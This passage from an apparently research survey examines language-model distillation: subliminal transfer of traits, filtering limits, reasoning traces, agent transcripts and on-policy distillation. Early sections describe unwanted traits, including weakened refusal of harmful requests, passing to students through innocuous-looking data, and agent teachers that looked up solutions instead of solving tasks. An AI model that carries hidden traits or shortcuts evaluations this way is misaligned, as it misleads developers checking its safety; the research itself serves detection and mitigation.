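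The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Giving the teacher a new trait shifts its weights slightly from that base. If the student starts from the same weights and trains to reproduce the teacher's output on any subject, its weights tend to shift in a similar direction, and it acquires the trait too. If the student starts from different weights, there is no reason to expect the same shift. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number data did not transfer a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

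More recent work shows that this condition is a strong tendency rather than a strict rule. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their pre-training data, only 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The condition mattered much less when students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, though an API that returns only text would not allow this kind of training.

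How much of a trait gets through? In June 2026, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured it for a teacher's willingness to answer harmful requests. They weakened each teacher's tendency to refuse by altering its internal activations, to varying degrees, and collected its answers to harmless prompts. They then trained a copy of the original model on those answers and tested it on 100 harmful requests. If $U$ is the percentage of unsafe answers, the transfer ratio is

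$$\tau = \frac{U_{\text{student of altered teacher}} - U_{\text{student of normal teacher}}}{U_{\text{altered teacher}} - U_{\text{normal teacher}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed to the student, and 1 means that the whole change did.

| Strength of alteration | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | $\tau$ for Llama-2 | $\tau$ for Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
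| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 students stayed almost as safe as before until their teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, and then absorbed 25% to 32% of the change. The Qwen students absorbed about a third of the change even at moderate strengths. These estimates come from two 7-billion-parameter models and a single automated judge. There was no comparison with randomly altered teachers, so some of the effect might come from altering the teacher in any way. Every student shared its teacher's base model, so the ratios don't apply to a company that trains its own base model on text from someone else's model.

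### What filtering can remove

Filtering is still useful for removing wrong answers, copies of test questions and openly harmful text. But because of subliminal learning, a student can pick up unwanted traits from a dataset that looks clean, at least when the teacher and student are from the same model family.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a student can pick up a teacher's preference from faithful paraphrases. They had a teacher model that favored a particular animal paraphrase sentences they had chosen, and kept only the paraphrases judged faithful. A student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points after training on paraphrases of sentences about unrelated subjects, and by 18.1 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. A second automated judge disagreed with only about 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals,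 but for those two, reading the data would not have revealed that it carried the teacher's preference.

Another approach is to estimate mathematically which examples pushed the student towards the trait, regardless of what the text says. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried three such methods and got inconsistent results. The best worked well on a Qwen model's preference for dogs but much less well on its preference for elephants. Ignoring individual tokens during training worked better than dropping whole examples. The most effective signal overall was the set of tokens, about a tenth of the data, where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Finding these tokens requires several versions of the teacher, which a customer of a closed model will not have.

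Changing the training has given better results than cleaning the data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student's drift from its base model early in training, then relaxed the penalty. In tests with worked maths solutions, this cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal from 3.32 to 0.85 points, while the average gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. One of the five models, from the Llama family, lost 7.3 points of its maths gain.

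A developer should record which model wrote its training data and test both that model and the student for unwanted traits. The tests need to be broad because students sometimes acquire a trait that is similar but not identical to the teacher's, as Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. A check for the teacher's trait alone could miss it.

In these experiments, student models picked up preferences, refusals and, in the work by Mansurov and colleagues, some benchmark knowledge, but not a broad skill such as programming. The results therefore do not show a hidden channel for frontier ability.

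### Telling copied style from acquired ability

An evaluator can start by measuring style and ability separately. If a student resembles its teacher more and more as training data grows, but its accuracy stays flat, it is learning style. Gudibande and colleagues checked how often a student used a list when ChatGPT had used one. The untuned LLaMA model did so 13% of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time, so 83% is a sensible ceiling. The student had closed about 97% of the gap in list-making, but on Natural Questions the larger student's score had moved further from ChatGPT's.

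Evaluators need to check accuracy with methods that good presentation can't influence, such as running the code, comparing answers with a key or asking experts to look for errors. Ratings from non-experts and preference judgments from another model are weak evidence of ability.

Practising on near-copies of the test, like imitating style, can make a student look more generally able than it is. One way to check for this is to sort the test questions by how closely they resemble the training data. For phi-1, 71 HumanEval problems had a close match among its training exercises and 93 did not. Phi-1 solved 81.7% of the first group, against 57.7% for StarCoder, but only 26.9% of the second, against 29.0%. Its whole lead came from problems similar to its training exercises, though roughly matching StarCoder on the rest was still impressive for a model of its size.

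New questions help for the same reason. A separate team wrote 50 unusual problems for phi-1 without seeing its exercises, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, whereas phi-1 had led by 17 points on HumanEval. Phi-1 also beat its earlier version, which had not trained on the exercises, by 15 points on the same problems. Training on the exercises therefore improved its performance on new problems, even though HumanEval exaggerated how well it compared with other models.

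An evaluator could also train a second student on answers that keep the teacher's tone and layout but contain wrong facts or faulty code. Any improvement this student shares with the first can't come from the content of the teacher's answers.

A student's lack of resemblance to another model is only weak evidence that it didn't learn from that model. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student can perform well and still make substantially different predictions from its teacher. A developer can also rewrite a teacher's answers in its own house style before training on them, so a student that learned from Claude or ChatGPT may sound nothing like either.

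## Testing what a student learns from reasoning traces and agent transcripts

Developers trained the imitation models of 2023 on ChatGPT's finished answers, which showed what a good reply looked like but little about how to work one out. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds open datasets of reasoning traces, recounts how developers could train smaller models on such traces once reasoning models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 made them visible to users. Student models' scores on hard tests then rose far more than they had with chat transcripts.

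### From question to training example

A developer starts by sending the teacher questions, preferably hard ones with known answers, usually several times each. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, includes an example about choosing $n$ positive numbers that add up to 17 to minimise a certain sum of square roots. The question is which $n$ makes the minimum a whole number. The teacher first treats the sum as the length of a path, then switches to calculus and gets $\sqrt{n^4+289}$. Because this looks too simple, it rechecks its steps before factorising 289 and reaching $n=12$.

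To check this answer, a program only has to compare 12 with the answer key. For code, the program runs the teacher's solution on test cases. Some competition sites keep their test cases private, so for one stage of R1's training DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate new test cases. DeepSeek threw out the tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught faulty solutions. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek had another of its models judge whether the teacher's answer agreed with the reference answer. Comparing final answers does not check the steps, so a trace that reaches the right answer by luck can pass.

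DeepSeek then discarded wrong answers and traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Developers also remove questions that closely resemble those in the benchmarks they plan to use. They train the student on the remaining examples with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it learns to reproduce the trace as part of the response.

Checking the answers seems to matter less than one would expect. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to maths questions, selected half of them in several different ways, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each selection. The student trained on a random half averaged 41.6% across eight tests, while the one trained on a half that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0%. In code and science, no filter clearly beat using all the answers. One possible reason is that removing wrong answers also removes the hardest questions, whose traces may still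 contain useful methods.

### The R1 distillations

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six students trained on 804,745 examples. About 395,000 of the examples covered mathematics, 211,000 code, 20,000 science and logic, and 178,000 general tasks such as writing. The reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1, and some of the rest came from data for an older model. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled about 4.3 billion, nearly thirty times as many as the largest set of ChatGPT conversations in the study by Gudibande and colleagues. DeepSeek trained these students using only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

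| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
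| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

AIME is a 30-problem competition for strong American high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing barely helps. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME and MATH, but it scored 16 points lower on GPQA's science questions and about half as high on a coding benchmark. That pattern fits the earlier evidence that facts are harder to pass on than methods, because GPQA requires scientific knowledge, which small models have less of.

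Distillation closed about 86% of the 32-billion-parameter student's gap to R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH and 58% on GPQA. These estimates use baseline scores of 26.7%, 84.0% and 49.0% on the three tests, which *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the standard assistant of that size. They are rough because the groups tested their models differently and DeepSeek may have started from another version of Qwen.

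DeepSeek also tested whether a student could do as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions. The resulting model was good by the standards of the time, but the distilled student scored 25.6 points higher on AIME, 7.1 higher on GPQA and 17 higher on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek concluded that a small model gains more from a stronger model's traces than from its own trial and error, and needs less computation.

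The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher. DeepSeek had already run reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters, an expense that a laboratory avoids by distilling a rival's model. DeepSeek noted that applying reinforcement learning to the distilled students could improve them substantially, and that surpassing the best existing models might still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

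### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few traces a student needs. They collected 59,029 questions and got a trace for each from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model. They dropped faulty examples and most of the questions that two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

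The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME, so the student closed 70% of the original gap. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the student tried to stop made it continue, which raised its AIME score further to 56.7%. That extra gain came from using more computing power on each question, not from the teacher, so it shouldn't count towards a leak.

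The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a score of 50.0% means 15 right answers instead of 8. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen traces gave 11, and training on all 59,000 gave 16. The random set did clearly worse than the selected 1,000, but the test is too small to show whether the full set did better. The automated grader marked the answers correct in only 53.6% of the selected traces.

The experiment also took more from the teacher than the 1,000 selected traces. Muennighoff and colleagues had to request all 59,000 first, because the selection depended on the length of the traces. A developer who chose the questions another way, or reused somebody else's list, would need far fewer requests.

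More data seems to help, with diminishing returns. Bespoke-32B, an open model trained on 17,000 traces, scored 63.3% on AIME, while DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. The comparison is loose because both models learned from R1 instead of Gemini.

### New ability or existing ability

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples had such a large effect because the trillions of tokens in the student's pre-training data already included a great deal of reasoning. In their view, the fine-tuning "just activates" an ability the student already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the same experiment, likewise describes reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights".

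Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and reached a different conclusion about distillation. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It is ordinary accuracy when $k=1$, and when $k$ is in the hundreds it roughly shows which problems the model can solve at all, including those it rarely solves.

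Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one in 30% of attempts and the other in 3%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16.5% to 47.5%. But given 100 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a $1-0.97^{100}$, or 95%, chance of solving the second. Its average is then about 98%, while the trained model's can't exceed 50%.

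Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because the researchers read the base model's working on 25 very hard questions it had managed to answer and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

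Yue and colleagues then tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled student, and its curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, while a teacher's traces can introduce new ways of reasoning.

This is the best direct evidence that traces add ability, but it comes from a single student, which had also trained on billions of extra tokens, mostly mathematics and code. Training a second student on the same amount of ordinary mathematical text, or on traces from a model no better than itself, would show whether the teacher's reasoning made the difference. The other half of the conclusion, about reinforcement learning, is also in dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities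 of its base model if the training follows a suitable curriculum.

The two results on distillation are compatible, because Muennighoff and colleagues gave a large student 1,000 traces and DeepSeek gave a much smaller one 800,000. A thousand examples can teach a model to work slowly and check itself, but they can hardly teach it a subject. Hundreds of thousands could well contain methods the student would almost never have produced. A large gain from a few thousand traces is therefore probably elicitation. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train copies of the same student on 1,000, 30,000 and 800,000 traces and plot pass@k for each on new problems.

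The student's size also matters. All six of DeepSeek's students trained on the same examples, yet the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6%. Some of that difference probably existed before training, since larger models tend to start out stronger.

Reinforcement learning can bring out some of this ability without traces. DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have been trained on that model's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

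### Choosing a teacher

OpenThoughts found that a weaker model can be a better teacher. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on traces from three models, using 31,600 examples each time. With QwQ-32B as the teacher for maths questions, the student averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% with R1 and 30.6% with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ was also the best teacher for code questions, by about two points. Yet R1 is the stronger model, beating QwQ by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

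The choice of questions mattered much more. With R1 as the teacher throughout, the best source of coding questions gave an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Asking the teacher each question 16 times was a good way to get more data, and drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing in many others.

Guha and colleagues used the best choices, with QwQ as the teacher, to build a set of 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size. Some of that lead is doubtful, because they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2% on GPQA, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure would cut the lead on that test from more than 20 points to less than five.

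The developers of Olmo 3 apparently had similar trouble. Lambert, who worked on Olmo, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* that both projects found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher was often a smaller model nobody expected. He gives no figures for Olmo, and its recipe used OpenThoughts data, so his account is not fully independent confirmation.

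These results don't show that a weak teacher is enough. QwQ was a good reasoning model, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a very poor teacher. But once several capable open-weight models exist, a developer may gain nothing by switching to the best closed model as a teacher.

### Agent transcripts

To record an agent transcript, a developer sets up a sealed computing environment with a task, such as fixing a known bug in a program. Software called a harness passes the teacher's commands to the environment and returns the output. For many tasks, an automatic test can show whether the teacher succeeded.

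Agent transcripts have to be filtered for some problems that short maths answers don't have. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe work at Nvidia in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They removed transcripts in which the teacher had found the solution in a project's edit history or on the internet. They also removed unfinished jobs, malformed commands and repetitive loops. During training they computed the loss only on the teacher's turns, because students did worse when they also learned to predict the computer's replies.

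In the most detailed open study, *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 transcripts from GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Qwen3-32B's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B before | After 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 7.5% | 26.2% |
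| Aider Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 28.9% | 32.4% |
| BFCL-Parity (calling tools correctly) | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| MedAgentBench (healthcare tasks) | 6.8% | 47.8% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 9.3% | 44.0% |

The training tasks came from software repair and questions about Linux and the cryptocurrency platform Tezos. The researchers did not use the last five benchmarks while developing their method, so the improvement on healthcare and finance is good evidence that the student became better at agent work in general. Some of the improvement may only be skill at operating the harness. Before training, a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, scored 5.3% on 100 SWE-bench tasks in the harness used for training, but 13.2% on the benchmark when the researchers took its best result from several harnesses.

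The strongest model was again not the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, using 10,000 transcripts from each. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, was the worst teacher even though it performed best on these benchmarks. Its student solved 21.7% of the SWE-bench tasks and 3.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 28.0% and 8.6% for GLM-4.7's student. Raoof and colleagues do not explain why. If OpenAI's interface hid most of the model's reasoning, the student would have seen the commands without the reasoning behind them, and a developer with access to the full reasoning might train a better student.

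The variety of tasks limited the student's scores. When the researchers recorded more attempts at the same tasks, scores stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 transcripts, but they kept rising when a model had rewritten the 997 Tezos questions into more than 21,000 variants. Results on the SWE-bench subset differed by about 30 points across 95 sources of tasks. The number of transcripts is therefore a poor measure of how much a student could have learned.

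Singhal and colleagues tested transcripts at an earlier stage of training. They midtrained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on 100 billion tokens, with or without agent transcripts, and then gave every version the same 100 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning.

| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Code and related records, without transcripts | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
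| The same with transcripts added | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The transcripts accounted for most of the gain, although they made up only 10% to 15% of the researchers' recipe. The gains were much smaller than in the other study because every version was also fine-tuned at length on agent tasks. A developer that already has plenty of transcripts should expect a modest gain from adding more.

In a longer run of 500 billion tokens, the model also solved more SWE-bench tasks when it had three attempts at each. Singhal and colleagues infer that midtraining enabled the model to solve tasks it couldn't solve before, rather than only making it more reliable on those it could. Three attempts are too few to establish this, since a model could easily fail three times at a task it can occasionally solve. The result also doesn't show how much the transcripts contributed, because most of the text in that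 run was ordinary code and project records.

### Seeding a new domain

Lambert argues that traces matter most when a developer moves into a field where its models are weak. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could write some physics prompts, buy answers from a frontier model and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. It would then still need to produce and filter much more data before running extensive reinforcement learning. Because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, he expects distillation to account for less and less of a model's final performance.

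The first part of the argument, about seeding, has good support. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| About 10,000 transcripts | 23.7% | 6.7% |
| The same transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 13.5% |

Reinforcement learning has little to reward when a model almost never succeeds. Training on the transcripts raised the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. Some fields don't need this first step. DeepSeek raised its large base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% using reinforcement learning alone, and that model had already seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pre-training.

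The evidence is more mixed on whether reinforcement learning is needed for the remaining gains. Raoof and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 transcripts with no reinforcement learning. It averaged 27.4% across seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 27.9% of the student trained with both transcripts and reinforcement learning. It scored seven points higher on the full SWE-bench Verified and about three points lower on Terminal-Bench. For a student of this size, then, training on more of a teacher's transcripts could largely replace reinforcement learning.

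Results on mathematics and coding tests are similar. Guha and colleagues compared two models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled student. The student averaged 42.9%, and the two models averaged 51.6% and 52.9%. OpenThoughts reached 55.3% with traces alone, though from a different starting model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled student scored higher on every test than the same-size version trained only by reinforcement learning.

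These results all come from students with at most 32 billion parameters, and from far less reinforcement learning than a leading laboratory would use. They show that training on traces can take a small model most of the way to a good teacher's performance, but not that it can produce a leading model. All six of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on AIME, MATH and GPQA. Lambert's argument is therefore stronger for developers close to the frontier, who have few better models to copy, than for those content to follow some distance behind.

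Training a student on too many traces may even limit its later gains. Raoof and colleagues found that students with less fine-tuning gained more from reinforcement learning, and Singhal and colleagues limit the share of transcripts in midtraining partly because very long fine-tuning can reduce later gains. This supports Lambert's view that distillation's share of the credit is falling, but developers still need model-written data. Nvidia's midtraining collection alone contains 39 billion tokens of agent transcripts, about nine times as much text as DeepSeek used for its R1 students.

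## Testing what a student learns from explanations, grades and feedback

Tutoring is teaching adapted to a particular student, unlike a reasoning trace, which is the same for every student. A teacher model can tutor a weaker model by explaining things to it, grading its attempts against a list of criteria (a rubric), correcting its mistakes, or writing instructions for it to consult while it works.

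### Explanations for a weaker model

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) is an early experiment with models that are now far out of date. It tested a small model, Flan-T5-Large, on questions that require combining several facts. The small model answered 58% correctly using its own reasoning, 63% when it read a larger model's explanation before each answer, and 71% when the larger model explained only the 40% of questions where it expected to help most. Explaining every question worked less well because some of the explanations were wrong. However, the larger model used the correct answers to choose which questions to explain, and without them the benefit of choosing was much smaller.

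Saha and colleagues also tried personalising the explanations by showing the teacher human explanations that had corrected this student's wrong answers and asking it to write similar ones. With a larger pair of Meta's LLaMA models, personalising added 2.4 points, but this was not statistically significant ($p = 0.09$).

Microsoft's Orca, also from 2023, included explanations in its training data. Its developers told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers, sometimes as if to a five-year-old, and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca roughly matched ChatGPT and scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, one of that year's imitation models. Orca had far more training data than Vicuna, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the explanations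 alone. The explanations also weren't adapted to Orca's weaknesses, so Orca is more a forerunner of trace training than an example of tutoring.

### Training a teacher to explain

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model specifically to teach. Working at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, they gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both a problem and its correct solution, so that it only had to write the reasoning connecting the two. Another small Qwen model played the student, and the teacher's reward was

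$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

The term $r^{\text{SS}}$ is high when the student gives the correct solution a high probability after reading the explanation. On its own, it would reward an explanation that just repeated the solution. The penalty $r^{\text{KL}}$ grows when the explanation contains steps that are likely for the teacher, which has seen the solution, but unlikely for a student that has seen only the question. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

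Cetin and colleagues then fine-tuned new students on the teacher's explanations. They compared these students with others trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same problems. Another company, Bespoke Labs, had collected and cleaned up those traces.

| Student | Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| 7 billion | 17,000 R1 traces | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% |
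| 7 billion | 17,000 explanations | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% |
| 32 billion | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 32 billion | 1,000 R1 traces | 46.7% | 92.6% | 57.5% |
| 32 billion | 1,000 explanations | 60.0% | 94.0% | 60.1% |
| 32 billion | 17,000 R1 traces | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| 32 billion | 17,000 explanations | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% |

With 17,000 examples, each student scored only one AIME problem higher when trained on the explanations than on R1's traces, so it is safer to say that the explanations matched the traces than that they beat them. Even a match is striking, since R1 has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as the small teacher. Training the teacher to explain made a large difference. When Cetin and colleagues instead trained a teacher of the same size to solve problems, and used its raw traces to prepare a student for reinforcement learning, the student ended up slightly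 worse than it began.

A developer with a stock of solved problems may therefore need little from a frontier model. It may still need some traces, because the small teacher first learned the format from a short round of fine-tuning on Bespoke's R1 traces. The method also does not help with problems that nobody has solved.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation does away with the teacher's text altogether. Thinking Machines describes a training step roughly as follows:

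1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes the probability it would have given to the same tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The program scores each token by subtracting the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

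For a prompt $s$ and a student's response $y$, this minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{student}}}\left[\sum_t \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with student and teacher swapped, so researchers call it reverse KL. It averages over what the student writes, whereas the version in Hinton's method averages over what the teacher would write.

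Suppose the prompt asks for 12 + 3 × 4, and the student adds before multiplying. It writes "First add 12 and 3 to get 15, then multiply by 4 to get 60." Three of its tokens might score like this:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Almost all the penalty falls on "add", where the student went wrong. The answer, 60, is not penalised because it follows from the earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use only the fact that 60 is wrong, and would penalise every token in the response equally.

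Feedback in ordinary reinforcement learning carries a fixed amount of information per attempt, while in on-policy distillation the amount grows with the length of the response. To measure the difference, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in seven to ten times fewer updates, and the company put the saving in computing power at 50 to 100 times, excluding the computing power used to train the teacher. Distillation lets a student learn a strategy more quickly once another model has found it by trial and error.

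In another test, the student made 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the teacher's scores on those attempts were enough to bring the student roughly level with the teacher on AIME. Counting the different questions is therefore a poor way to measure how much teaching took place.

### Several teachers for one student

Laboratories now use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. The developer fine-tunes one general model, makes several copies and trains each copy with reinforcement learning in a different field. The general model then becomes the student and attempts prompts from every field. For each attempt, the specialist in the prompt's field scores every token.

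In a controlled test with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student closed an average of 94% of the gap with its specialists. Reinforcement learning on all the fields together closed 88%.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench (following instructions) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 45.4% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% |
| Specialist in each field | 54.8% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% |
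| Student after | 51.5% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% |
| Student after, with an outside maths teacher | 45.6% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 50.6% |

For the last row, Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, and the student learned no mathematics. When they used the larger model's 64 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the token the student had written, the student's AIME scores fell below 1%. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the two models, because the larger model's probabilities started out about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's did. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the method works only if teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher can do something that the student's training has not already covered.

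*Open-MOPD* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter student still lagged much further behind its teachers in some fields than in others, even though the teachers were specialists from the same origin and every prompt went to the right teacher. One reason is that fields with longer responses take up more of the training.

Because the specialists are copies of the student's own starting model, this kind of distillation mostly transfers ability within a laboratory. Outside models contribute earlier, as in Ma and colleagues' first round of fine-tuning, which included responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

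### Correcting the student's own mistakes

Feedback on a student's errors can teach more per token than finished examples because finished examples cover only situations that the teacher gets into. A student that makes an early mistake soon reaches situations its training never covered, where it tends to make more mistakes. Many of the tokens in finished examples also go to things the student can already do, or to the teacher's phrasing.

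Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, tested this on agents that operate websites, using only text from the teacher, GPT-5.5. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student on the teacher's successful runs, then let it attempt the training tasks. For each failed run, GPT-5.5 found the earliest mistake and rewrote every step from there, including the student's reasoning, plan and notes. Before rewriting, it read samples of the student's writing so it could imitate the style.

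| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Teacher's successful runs | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 30.4% |
| Teacher takes over after the mistake and finishes the task | 25.6% |
| Teacher corrects the student's steps in its own style | 33.0% |
| Teacher corrects the student's steps in the student's style | 41.1% |
| (GPT-5.5 itself) | 70.9% |

The most useful comparison is with the takeover method, which did worse. Both methods start from the student's failures, but after a takeover the student trains on situations that the teacher has reached. The style of the corrections also mattered. When they were written in the teacher's own style, the action that fixed the mistake accounted for only a few percent of the training loss, and most of the rest came from unfamiliar wording in the reasoning.

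The corrections also raised the student's score more per token than the successful runs did. GPT-5.5 read at least 21.8 million tokens to produce the successful runs, which raised the score by about 1.3 points per million tokens. Finding and correcting the mistakes took about 4.5 million tokens and raised the score by 2.5 points per million. The comparison is rough because the corrections built on the earlier training and the token counts leave out hidden reasoning.

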